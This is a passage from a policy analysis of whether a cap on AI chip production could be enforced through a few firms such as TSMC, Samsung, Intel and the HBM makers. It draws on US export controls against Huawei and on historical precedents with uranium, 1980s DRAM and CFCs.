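The last two rows matter most, since a firm that agreed to a cap would presumably comply in all its factories. TSMC alone could stop at least 80 percent of world output by withholding both its dies and its packaging. TSMC, Samsung and Intel together could stop about 96 percent. If SMIC also complied, nearly all the rest would stop.

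SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron and CXMT, which make memory, are an alternative group of the same size. To stop 99 percent of supply, CXMT would have to stop supplying ordinary memory for AI chips as well as HBM. Packaging is the worst stage at which to aim for 99 percent, because all the small packagers would have to comply, including China's JCET, Tongfu and Huatian.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a paper on verifying AI agreements, argues that a halt to chip production is feasible because only a handful of fabs, packagers and HBM producers exist. These results support that conclusion, since a cap would need only four firms to comply. But the paper bases its argument on the number of producers, which would have been a poor guide to how many had to comply at the logic step in 2025, when the two smallest producers outside China could have replaced most of the largest one's AI output.

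Some numbers in the table could easily change. If TSMC has 85 percent of advanced capacity, as Intel's output suggests, stopping 80 percent at the logic step takes three firms. The entries for TSMC alone depend on how small its packaging rivals are. If those rivals doubled their output, TSMC's withdrawal would leave 20 percent of production outside China unaffected, and a 90 percent target would also require Samsung and Intel.

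TSMC's rivals in packaging may well double their output soon. Chiam and colleagues noted that Nvidia had already used Amkor to package H200s for China, and that Amazon and Google were adopting Intel's EMIB to different degrees. Bajarin (2026), in *The GPU Tsunami*, noted that a cloud company can send packaging work to Intel without trusting it to make the main die. He also judged that Samsung's packaging capacity for outside customers was still far below TSMC's. A cap that relied on TSMC alone would therefore weaken each year, but one that also covered Intel and Samsung would still control the supply of dies.

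The count of three foundries is more stable, but it could change. Japan's Rapidus would join the list if its 2-nanometre fab succeeds. Chinese output could also grow beyond 4 percent of a capped total, and then even a 90 percent target might require SMIC to comply.

### Chips that avoid the scarce parts

The table also assumes that hold-outs would keep making the same kinds of chips as today, but a designer that couldn't get HBM might build chips without it.

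Groq's chips, which rely on a very fast type of on-die memory called SRAM, are one example. Nvidia now sells the latest version, the Groq 3. According to SamMobile (2026), it holds 500 megabytes and can read data at up to 150 terabytes a second, about seven times as fast as HBM4. But it would take 576 of them to match the 288 gigabytes of memory in a single B300.

Assuming each wafer yields about 50 working chips, Groq's 15,000 wafers would provide as much memory as 1,300 B300s. Even all 335,000 hold-out wafers from the 2025 example would match only about 29,000 B300s. Groq chips could still serve many users of small models, but TrendForce notes that reliance on SRAM limits the size of the models they can run. NVIDIA sells the chips to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which use HBM. Missing chips like these would leave a fairly small gap in an HBM cap.

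Chips with slower external memory are a bigger problem. Huawei's prompt-reading chip, the Ascend 950PR, uses no HBM, yet it accounts for 43 percent of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026. A designer outside China could build a similar chip with ordinary DRAM, which many more factories make. A cap on HBM might therefore lead designers to make more of these chips rather than reduce their total output.

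This also matters for how a cap defines an AI chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with notes, suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips by their large HBM capacity and matrix-multiplication circuits, though it expects designs to change. A rule requiring both features would miss the 950PR and the Groq 3.

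Chipmakers could use older processes to get around a cap on advanced logic. TSMC earned 11 percent of its wafer revenue from 7-nanometre chips in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 66 percent from finer processes, according to TrendForce. If a cap covered only the 5-nanometre class and finer, TSMC could comply and still make AI dies on its older lines.

Those dies would be a poor substitute. Judging by Huawei's 910C, which uses a 7-nanometre-class process, matching the computing power of one H100 takes 2.5 dies and 160 gigabytes of HBM, while the H100 has one die and 80 gigabytes. Older processes save advanced wafers but can need twice as much HBM, so they would help hold-outs very little if memory was also scarce. Extending the cap to 7 nanometres would cover these dies without adding a firm to the list, since TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC are already on it.

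Consumer GPUs, the graphics chips in gaming PCs, need neither HBM nor advanced packaging. They can train and run AI models, but each has little memory. Nvidia's RTX 5090, its top gaming card of 2025, has 32 gigabytes, so it would take nine to match the memory of one B300. Connections between gaming cards are also much slower than those between data-centre chips, so gaming cards are inefficient for training large models.

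Gaming chips could still become important if governments capped only HBM or packaging. The 400,000 or so advanced wafers that AI chips used in 2025 would then be free for other products, and Nvidia could use them to make larger gaming chips for data centres. A cap on logic would cover these chips, because TSMC also makes Nvidia's consumer GPUs. TSMC or a regulator would have to decide which graphics chips count towards the quota. A limit on each chip's computing power would probably work better than a rule based on whether the seller calls it a gaming product.

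## What happened when governments ordered chokepoint firms to stop selling

The minimum sets of firms are based on the assumptions that a firm stops supplying when a government orders it to and that no other firm soon replaces it. Governments have already given such orders to TSMC, ASML and the HBM makers, mostly through US export controls on China. Each order cut off one company or one country while the firm kept selling to everyone else, so it required much less of the firm than a production cap would. The orders are still the best evidence on how fast these firms comply, how much buyers stock up beforehand and how long substitutes take to develop.

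### TSMC stops making chips for Huawei

In May 2020 the US Commerce Department extended its sanctions on Huawei to foreign chipmakers that use US equipment in their production lines. From May 15 these chipmakers needed a licence for new Huawei orders, and they had until September 14 to ship existing ones, according to Caixin (2020). Huawei was TSMC's second-largest customer. *TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions* (TechCentral, 2020) says Nikkei reported within three days that TSMC had stopped taking Huawei's orders. TSMC ended shipments to Huawei on September 15 and told investors to expect none in the fourth quarter, according to *TSMC Won’t Sell Chips to Huawei in Fourth Quarter* (Caixin, 2020).

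TSMC's supply to Huawei, one of its largest customers, therefore fell to zero in four months. Most of that delay was deliberate. A foundry and packager need about four months to turn wafers into finished chips, so the delay let TSMC complete the orders it had already started. Huawei had a strong incentive to take as many chips as TSMC could finish in that time.

The first version of the rule covered chips that foundries made to Huawei's own designs, but it seemed to let US companies keep selling Huawei their own chips, as the law firm Skadden (2020) pointed out. The department closed this gap in August and added 38 Huawei affiliates to its blacklist, the Entity List (Best, Dayanim and colleagues, 2020, *Commerce Simplifies—but Expands—the Foreign Direct Product Rule for Huawei*).

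The order hardly hurt TSMC, because other customers wanted the capacity that Huawei had lost. TSMC's revenue was already growing by 29 percent a year when the order came, thanks to demand from 5G networks. In the last quarter of 2020, its first without Huawei, it reported revenue of $12.7 billion, up from $10.4 billion in the second quarter.

A substitute took about three years to appear. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. TSMC had begun mass production at 7 nanometres in 2018, so SMIC was five years behind.

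The US government left most of the checking to TSMC. This stopped Huawei's own orders, but in 2024 it emerged that TSMC had been making Huawei's dies on orders from another customer.

### The EUV machines that China never received

SMIC had ordered an EUV machine from ASML, but the Dutch government, under US pressure, let ASML's export licence lapse in 2019 and has not granted another. No machine had shipped, so China had no stockpile to use and no working example to copy. Seven years later, China's prototype had not yet made a chip. ASML's chief executive has said the ban will leave China 10 to 15 years behind.

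Compliance is also easier to check for EUV machines than for chips, because ASML services the few hundred that exist and would notice if one moved. Spare parts are harder to track, and some from older ASML machines reportedly ended up in China's EUV prototype.

The controls on other tools came later and worked less well. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of US tools to China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Japanese toolmakers could still supply many of the same fabs. The US, Japanese and Dutch governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan restricted 23 types of equipment from July, and the Netherlands began to require licences for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. By then Chinese firms were buying heavily, and SMIC now makes Huawei's dies on such machines.

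In these two cases, timing mattered more than the number of firms. One government stopped EUV sales by acting before the first delivery. For DUV machines, three governments had to agree, and the months they took let Chinese fabs stock up on equipment that will last for decades. John Moolenaar, who chairs the US House committee on China, similarly argued in a 2026 letter about further Dutch shipments that once the first machines arrive, officials have to justify a rollback instead of preventing an export.

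### Tool controls since 2023

China still accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), down from 29 percent in 2025. The MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress, would cut that share further. It would bar ASML from selling or servicing certain machines in China and put up to $9 billion of sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

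The bill covers immersion DUV machines, including support for those already in China, and gives allies 150 days to align their controls with it, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they refused, the United States could apply its own controls to foreign machines. The Dutch government and many members of parliament oppose the bill, and ASML says it would speed up China's efforts to build its own tools. Congress may not pass it before 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026).

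If the bill passes and ASML complies, it will be the first large test of what happens to a modern fab that loses service for its lithography machines. The result would help in designing a cap that relied on withdrawing service, though EUV machines would probably fail sooner.

The US government has also had to take enforcement action against US toolmakers. In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay a $252 million penalty for 56 shipments of equipment to SMIC, according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The equipment was worth about $126 million, and the penalty was the legal maximum. Applied Materials must also carry out two internal audits of its export compliance.

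The number of Chinese fabs to monitor is also growing. In April 2026 FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, described US letters restricting supplies to Hua Hong, another Chinese foundry, which was reportedly in line to take over some of SMIC's work on AI chips for Huawei. The controls also cover foreign-owned plants in China. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix had waivers to keep supplying their plants there, but the United States withdrew TSMC's in 2025, according to Fortune (2025).

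### A month's notice for HBM

The HBM order shows how much a buyer can stockpile with warning. On December 2, 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced limits on HBM sales to China and gave suppliers until the end of the month to comply. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million HBM stacks, worth about $1.4 billion, to Chinese customers that December. That is more than half of the roughly 13 million foreign stacks that Chinese firms acquired before the controls took effect.

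Some had started buying well before the announcement. According to Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company*, a report by CSIS, another Washington think tank, found that Huawei learned of the plan in August 2024 and bought HBM, mostly from Samsung, until the controls took effect. People in the industry thought Huawei might have secured at least a year's supply.

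Huawei's 910C needs eight 16-gigabyte memory stacks. If a fifth of packages failed, Samsung's December shipments would be enough for about 700,000 of these chips, or roughly 550,000 H100-equivalents. That is nearly two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in 2026.

After the deadline, legal sales to China practically stopped. US chip designers soon bought the memory that China could no longer buy, so the order changed who received it without lowering the total.

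China had no ready substitute. Almost two years later, CXMT was still preparing for regular production, and Huawei relied heavily on stockpiled and smuggled memory.

Regulators can't easily tell smuggled memory from stockpiled memory. TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart, found older-generation HBM in samples of the 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). A teardown can show who made a part but not whether the buyer got it before or after the deadline, so the memory's age is consistent with a stockpile but doesn't prove there was one.

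### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

TechInsights also uncovered the largest known failure of the controls. In autumn 2024 it took apart Huawei's 910B, an earlier AI chip, and found a logic die made by TSMC, which was supposed to have stopped selling to Huawei four years earlier. According to Fortune (2024), a Taiwanese official said TSMC learned on October 11 that chips for one of its customers had ended up with Huawei, stopped shipments to that customer and informed both governments.

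The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar* (2026) calls Sophgo a front company through which Huawei obtained millions of dies in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo denies any connection with Huawei.

US officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of the dies and that Huawei had them all, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, estimated that nearly 3 million dies matched Sophgo's design, according to heise's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*. Each 910C uses two dies, so these would be enough for 1 million to 1.5 million chips. Even if a fifth of packages failed, the rest would provide at least 600,000 and perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents, about as much as Huawei's expected output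 in 2026.

These orders were vital to Huawei but tiny for TSMC. The wafers were worth about $500 million, and TSMC's revenue in 2024 was about $90 billion. TSMC could have missed orders of that size without being unusually careless, and a diversion half as large would be even harder to notice.

### The foundry rule

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded with the Foundry Due Diligence Rule. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why foundries had struggled to police their customers. A customer can misstate what a chip will do. The foundry may not package the chip, and its contract may forbid it to study the design file. Even with the file, the foundry can find it hard to work out how powerful the finished chip will be.

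The rule therefore relies on facts that a foundry can check. A foundry knows which process it used, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. If a logic chip uses a process of the 16/14-nanometre class or finer, the foundry must presume it is a restricted AI chip. A trusted company can rebut this by confirming that the chip's transistor count is below a limit, which CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* puts at around 30 to 40 billion, depending on the date and whether the chip has HBM.

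BIS initially approved 33 chip designers and 24 packaging companies. Other designers from Taiwan and certain allied countries could qualify if the foundry vetted them and reported their orders to BIS every quarter. BIS gave this duty to the foundries because only a few can make such chips, far fewer than the companies that design or package them. A regulator enforcing a cap would have the same reason to start with the foundries.

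CSIS doubted that BIS had the capacity to enforce the new rules, because the agency would depend heavily on companies' own reports. But the rules appeared to change foundries' behaviour. CSIS noted reports that TSMC had stopped shipping some orders to packaging plants in China, even when an approved company owned the plant.

According to a July 2026 letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren (Senate Banking Committee, 2026), the foundry rule didn't require any licences itself but depended on the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that the Trump administration had stopped enforcing in May 2025. Warren argued that TSMC could therefore once again make chips for unvetted intermediaries outside China. Moolenaar asked BIS to confirm that the foundry rule still applied, though he noted that many companies seemed to assume it did.

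Meanwhile, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline for designers to apply for approval from April to December 31, 2026. For about 18 months, the main safeguard against a repeat of the Sophgo case therefore depended partly on how foundries chose to interpret the law.

### Penalties

The Commerce Department investigated TSMC, and Reuters reported in April 2025 that the company could be fined $1 billion or more (Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say*, 2025). The law allows penalties of up to twice the value of the shipments (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei*), so the figure is consistent with the estimated value of the wafers. The department does not appear to have announced a penalty since.

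A fine of $1 billion would be about 2 percent of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Other firms have paid less than the maximum fine. In 2023 the disk drive maker Seagate settled for $300 million after it shipped Huawei drives worth $1.1 billion. The German company Bosch agreed in 2026 to pay $36 million for unlicensed shipments of sensors and software to Huawei from September 2020 to September 2024, according to Evertiq's *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for unlicensed shipments to Huawei* (2026).

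Both the Bosch and Sophgo shipments went on for a long time before anyone stopped them. An annual production cap would need much faster checks, because if a regulator discovered a breach two years late, the extra chips would already be running in data centres.

### Chip controls in late 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its chip controls in January 2026 and tightened them in November. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule, allowed sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, where BIS had previously presumed that it would refuse. One condition was that the sales did not take foundry capacity away from US customers. In effect, BIS was treating advanced wafers as a limited supply to be shared out, as a cap would.

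The November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), covers Chinese companies that use AI chips in data centres abroad. Suppliers now need a licence if they know a data centre will provide such companies with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit, given in BIS's own unit in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), is equivalent to about 760 H100s. Chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, except for sales to US-owned companies that meet certain conditions.

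The same rule formally abolished the AI Diffusion Rule and left foundries fewer ways to clear orders from unapproved designers in countries where AI chips need a licence. This should narrow the gap that Warren and Moolenaar described, at least for the five added countries. The controls began with chips, then expanded to memory and foundry orders, and now to rented data centres, as buyers turned to other ways of getting computing power.

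### How far the results apply to a cap

The table compares the four main orders. The last column gives the time from the order to the first known substitute.

| Order | Notice before supply had to stop | Bought in advance | Chinese substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines, 2019 | None needed | Nothing | No working chips after 7 years |
| Huawei's orders at TSMC, 2020 | 4 months | Unknown | SMIC's 7-nanometre chips after 3 years |
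| Advanced DUV machines, 2023 | About 8 months | Much of the 180 machines imported in 2021–2024 | None in large-scale use |
| HBM, 2024 | 4 weeks, after months of rumours | Millions of stacks | Small quantities after almost 2 years |

TSMC and the HBM makers appear to have stopped their open sales on time, so a cap backed by the same governments could probably take effect within months, as the production schedule suggests. The firms had little choice because they all depend on US technology. They might respond more slowly to a cap without that legal pressure.

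Huawei could buy a year's supply of memory in a few months because the rest of the world used less than the factories could make. If every chip designer tried to stockpile at once before a cap, they could get only what was already in stock and what the factories made before the deadline. At 2026 rates, four months' notice would give factories time to make about 10 million H100-equivalents of new chips. Governments could reduce this stockpiling by counting production toward the cap from the day they announced it.

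The time Chinese firms needed to find substitutes is a poor guide to how long a cap on TSMC would last if other established producers refused to join. SMIC had to develop its process without EUV machines, but Samsung and Intel already have them. Their main delay would be adapting designers' chips to their own processes, which takes one to three years. The Chinese record is more relevant to a cap that all the established producers obeyed, because a newcomer would start from a position similar to SMIC's. However, SMIC could buy foreign DUV machines, and a newcomer under a strict cap might not be able to.

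The orders are also weak evidence of whether firms would accept large losses. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei while TSMC's own sales were booming, and the HBM makers lost their Chinese customers just before US demand absorbed everything they could make. Under a cap, no other AI customer could take the unsold chips. TSMC could offer some of the wafers to phone makers, probably at a lower price, and memory makers could return to ordinary DRAM. TSMC's CoWoS lines, however, have no comparable alternative use. ASML and the Dutch government are resisting a bill that threatens at most a fifth of the company's sales, so firms and their governments might well fight a cap that cost them more.

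A cap would be easier to enforce than these orders in one important respect. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but don't provide a way to do either. A limit on total output doesn't require that information. TSMC did not know where Sophgo's dies were going, but it knew how many it had made, and under a cap all of them would have counted towards its quota.

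A regulator would still need to know what kind of chip each die was for. A designer that lied about a chip's performance to get around export controls could also lie to keep it out of the quota. A cap modeled on the foundry rule could partly address this by counting every chip above a certain size made on an advanced process, unless a trusted company vouched for it. Suppliers of tools and materials would still have to know their customers, because they must refuse hold-outs while serving everyone else.

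Governments would also have to keep the cap in place. In November 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended for a year a rule that extended its controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies (BIS 2025). The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, and China's suspension of its rare earth restrictions was due to end a day later. The close dates suggest that each government suspended its controls in exchange for the other doing the same. A cap that depended on export controls could become part of a similar bargain, even if every chokepoint firm was still complying.

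## Earlier attempts to limit output through a few producers

A production cap would limit what firms make for everyone, whereas export controls stop them from selling to particular buyers. The closest precedents for a cap are government attempts to control the supply of uranium in the 1940s, memory chips in the 1980s and ozone-destroying chemicals from 1987, each through a fairly small number of producers. The attempt to control uranium failed within five years. The limits on memory chips raised prices but also helped new producers, and those on ozone-destroying chemicals largely succeeded despite one serious violation.

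### Buying up the world's uranium

In 1944 the United States and Britain set up the Combined Development Trust to buy rights to uranium and thorium ore around the world. They wanted to use the ore in their own atomic bombs and keep it from the Soviet Union. The richest known ore came from a single mine in the Belgian Congo, and the trust persuaded Belgium to grant it exclusive rights.

In a secret letter that December, Groves (1945) estimated that the trust countries controlled 97 percent of the uranium output of all countries then producing it. He called Russia's resources "far inferior" and thought the country could probably not use them unless it completely disregarded the cost.

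The Soviet Union did disregard the cost. It tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than four years after the letter. The test ended what the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010) calls a "shortlived atomic monopoly". Groves had expected the Soviets to need up to 20 years.

Groves's figure of 97 percent may well have been accurate, but it measured current output, and the Soviet Union could open new mines. The same letter gave a more useful estimate, that the trust countries controlled only 35 percent of the large, low-grade deposits that countries might develop if they ignored costs, and that Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves assumed that this would not matter for at least ten years.

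Groves also seems to have overlooked the land the Soviet army had just occupied. He mentioned neither Czechoslovakia nor eastern Germany, which supplied much of the early Soviet uranium, although miners had dug uranium ore at Jáchymov in Czechoslovakia for decades. Soviet teams had also found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945. Groves assumed in his letter that an atomic project needed a working stock of at least 100 tons, so by his own measure the Soviet Union had roughly enough to begin.

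Uranium was harder to control than AI chips would be in one respect. A first bomb needs little ore compared with world output, so the trust had to control almost all of the ore, and Groves admitted that complete control was impossible. A cap on AI chips could still work if firms that refused to comply made a tenth of current output.

The trust's mistake would be easy to repeat. China makes only 4 or 5 percent of the world's AI computing power, not much more than the 3 percent of uranium output that the trust did not control. But that share is a poor guide to what China could make after several years of pursuing chips as the Soviet Union pursued uranium. China's task would be harder than the Soviet Union's, because a government can get more low-grade ore, but not an EUV machine, just by sending more miners.

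### Ten companies and a price floor

By 1986 Japanese companies had roughly three-quarters of the world market for DRAM. US chipmakers accused them of dumping, or selling below a fair price. *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin, 1996) reports that Texas Instruments and Micron were the only US companies still making DRAM for sale to others by the end of 1985.

The United States and Japan settled the dispute in September 1986 with a five-year agreement (GATT, 1986). Japan promised to monitor its companies' costs and export prices, and the US Commerce Department calculated a minimum US price for each company every quarter.

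The agreement did not limit production, but Japan's trade ministry, MITI, had no direct way to raise prices, so it pressed companies to make fewer chips. GATT's *Japan – Trade in Semi-conductors* (1988), the report of a panel that heard a European complaint about the agreement, gives the fullest account of the cuts. According to a paper it quotes, which Japan gave the United States in April 1987, MITI told companies to cut production to 23 percent below its late-1986 level in the first quarter of 1987 and to 32 percent below that level in the second. If every Japanese DRAM maker had obeyed and nobody else had made more, world output would have fallen by about a quarter.

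The real cuts may have been smaller. Irwin gives only 10 percent for the February request. The two sources may use different baselines, but Japan was also trying to avoid US tariffs when it wrote the paper, so it had a reason to make its efforts sound impressive. When it defended itself before the GATT panel, Japan said that MITI had only published demand forecasts and that no company had a quota.

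MITI had few companies to deal with. In March 1987 the minister called in the chairman or president of each of the ten major chipmakers. Even so, the GATT panel found that some producers had continued as before until early 1987. Brokers bought cheap chips in Japan and resold them in South-East Asia. Some exporters split contracts into small consignments to avoid needing a licence, so MITI lowered the threshold from 1 million yen to 50,000 yen.

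Buyers found other ways around the price floor. Irwin describes traders who bought chips in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. A boot held about 25,000 chips, so a $2 difference in price per chip could save a buyer more than $40,000 a trip. Motorola bought unpackaged dies from Toshiba and assembled them in Malaysia, because the minimum prices did not apply to chips finished there. Buyers could evade a cap on AI chips in the same way if it counted only finished chips from certain factories.

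US officials looked for violations mainly by comparing prices. They calculated that Japanese DRAM was selling in other countries at 59 percent of its fair value in February 1987. The CIA also lured sales agents of the Japanese company Oki into selling DRAM below the minimum price in Hong Kong, and US negotiators showed the invoices to their Japanese counterparts. In March, Reagan (1987) announced tariffs on up to $300 million of Japanese exports, including computers and televisions, because Japan had not enforced the agreement.

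The companies then began to follow MITI's guidance more closely, and by November the US government was satisfied with their export prices. Some MITI officials were reportedly pleased about the tariffs, which gave companies a reason to obey. Although all ten companies could meet in one room, there were still too many of them to restrain themselves without a penalty.

### Who gained from higher memory prices

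DRAM normally gets cheaper every year as makers gain experience, but Irwin found that the price of a 256-kilobit chip rose from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. He attributes the rise to both the cuts and a boom in computer sales. A newspaper report from late 1987, *Japanese rein in chip output*, similarly blamed the chip shortage on cutbacks that coincided with a recovery in demand.

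The agreement also set minimum prices for EPROMs, another type of memory chip, but they had no such price bubble. US companies had never stopped making EPROMs, and Japan's share of the market was much smaller. Concentration therefore affected how far the restrictions could raise prices.

The higher prices made the restrictions profitable for the companies they bound. Shin (2015) cites estimates that Japanese producers made $3 billion to $4 billion in windfall gains. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Flawed Policy*, the economist Kenneth Flamm argued that the companies formed a cartel under MITI's guidance and later continued it privately. Makers of AI chips could also charge more under a cap, which might reduce their opposition.

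South Korean companies also gained, without having to cut output. Samsung had started selling DRAM in 1984, just before the price of its first product fell from about $3 to $0.30. Kim (1996), in *The Korean system of innovation and the semiconductor industry*, puts Samsung's accumulated losses at around $250 million by the end of 1986. The company kept investing, and its share of the world memory market rose from 1.4 percent in 1986 to 5.6 percent in 1988 and 10.2 percent in 1993. It became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Hyundai made its first profit on chips in 1988, and Goldstar, now LG, entered the DRAM market in 1989.

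The agreement probably did more to speed up Korea's rise than to cause it. Samsung and Hyundai had entered the industry before 1986, and their parent groups could cover years of losses. Shin also credits Samsung's early move to larger wafers and a good choice of chip design. But he and Kim agree that the higher prices came at a critical time, when the Korean companies needed to recover their first investments and pay for the next factories.

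High prices did not bring back the US companies that had left the DRAM market. Several of them planned a joint DRAM maker, U.S. Memories, in 1989, but it collapsed in January 1990 because too few investors and buyers would commit. The companies best placed to benefit from high prices already knew how to make DRAM. Similarly, if Samsung, Intel or SMIC stayed outside a cap on AI chips, they would be better placed to benefit than a company starting from nothing.

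The Korean companies also had help from the established producers. Shin reports that Korea imported 97 percent of its chipmaking equipment in 1989. According to Kim, about half the equipment it used in 1994 came from Japan. Hitachi licensed its technology to Goldstar, and Texas Instruments paid Hyundai to make DRAM for it from 1986 to 1991, which taught Hyundai how to improve its production. The agreement did not prevent any of this. A cap on AI chips would be much harder to undermine in this way if ASML and the other toolmakers refused to supply hold-outs.

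The price controls did not last long. The GATT panel ruled in 1988 that Japan's measures, though not legally binding on companies, broke the rules against export restrictions. In March 1989 Japan told GATT that it would abolish the committee behind MITI's production forecasts, according to SUNS (1989). US computer makers, which had to pay the higher prices, organised against the agreement that year. The two governments dropped its minimum prices in 1991, a year before Samsung became the market leader.

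### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, stable chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They destroy the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In the mid-1980s roughly 20 companies made most of the world's CFCs, though China, India and the Soviet bloc had their own plants. DuPont, the largest producer, made about half of US output and a quarter of the world's.

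DuPont opposed regulation of CFCs for more than a decade, then supported international limits in 1986. In early March 1988 it was still refusing to stop production. Three weeks later, after a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was thinning, it announced that it would phase out CFCs. Historians disagree about how much the science influenced this decision and how much DuPont expected to earn from substitutes. CFCs brought in only about 2 percent of its revenue, so it could afford to give them up.

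Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. The original treaty required industrialised countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level from 1989, cut it by 20 percent from 1993 and halve it from 1998. The limits on production were similar but slightly looser. As substitutes improved, governments tightened the schedule, requiring industrialised countries to end almost all production and use by 1996 and developing countries to do so by 2010.

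The treaty also gave countries reasons to join. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also restricted imports of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators, so a non-member would lose export markets. A fund paid developing countries to switch away from CFCs, and in 1999 it agreed to give China $150 million to close its CFC plants. Every country eventually joined.

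Under this system, world production fell from about a million tonnes a year to almost nothing, even though the original producers weren't hard to replace. A small plant can make CFC-11, the type used in foam, from chemicals with other legal uses. The phase-out worked mainly because users had alternatives and producers had something else to sell.

### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues showed that somebody was making CFC-11 again. Emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent, since 2012, although countries had reported almost no production since 2006. They could tell because the amount of CFC-11 in the air was falling more slowly than it should have.

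That summer the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces admitted using CFC-11. They said it was cheaper than the legal alternative, which China's own limits had made scarcer. In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace part of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. Emissions there had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, give or take 3,000, which was at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase. The source of the rest is unknown, because much of the world is too far from any monitoring station.

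China inspected foam factories, closed illegal plants and prosecuted some of the people responsible. Global emissions fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, close to their level before the increase. Most of the remaining emissions came from leaks in old foam and equipment.

The plants made more CFC-11 than escaped into the air, because most of it stays in the foam for years. A UN expert panel estimated in 2019 that the increase in emissions required 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes of new production a year, which is 10 to 18 percent of the 1980s peak. A violation of this relative size would probably break a cap on AI chips that allowed hold-outs a tenth of current output. The CFC-11 violation went on for about six years before anyone reported it.

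### Which case AI chips resemble most

Three famous, well-documented cases can't show how likely a cap on AI chips is to fail, because less well-known attempts may have gone differently. Other examples, such as oil cartels or the quotas on opium-based medicines, might reveal other problems. Each outcome also had several causes, so nobody can say how long the uranium monopoly would have lasted if the Soviet army had not reached Saxony.

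The uranium case alone shows that controlling nearly all current output does not guarantee control of future supply. The earlier cases also show several ways a limit can weaken, and roughly how long that took.

| | Uranium | Memory chips | CFCs | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | One very rich mine and a few others | Ten Japanese companies | About 20 companies, plus plants in China, India and the Soviet bloc | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC for logic dies |
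| Could others replace them? | Yes, with poorer ore at high cost | Yes, but Samsung took eight years to take the lead | Yes, with small and simple plants | Slowly, and only with advanced tools |
| Incentive to enter | A government wanted a bomb at any price | Higher prices | Weak, except where substitutes were scarce | High prices and national security |
| How others found out | Fallout from the Soviet test | Price comparisons and a CIA sting | Measurements of the air | Chip teardowns, so far |

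AI chips are closest to uranium in 1945 in their number of producers, since one mine was then as dominant as TSMC is now. They are more like memory chips in how hard the producers are to replace, because a newcomer needs years of manufacturing experience as well as money. Modern AI chips are probably harder to copy than DRAM was in the 1980s, when Samsung could buy nearly all its equipment abroad. A newcomer could not do that under a cap that toolmakers obeyed.

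A cap on AI chips would give new producers two incentives to enter the market. It would raise prices, as the Japanese cuts did for DRAM, and some governments would want the chips whatever they cost, as in the uranium case. These incentives are the biggest difference from the CFC case, because foam makers could switch to another chemical, which DuPont could sell them, but AI developers have no good substitute for computing power.

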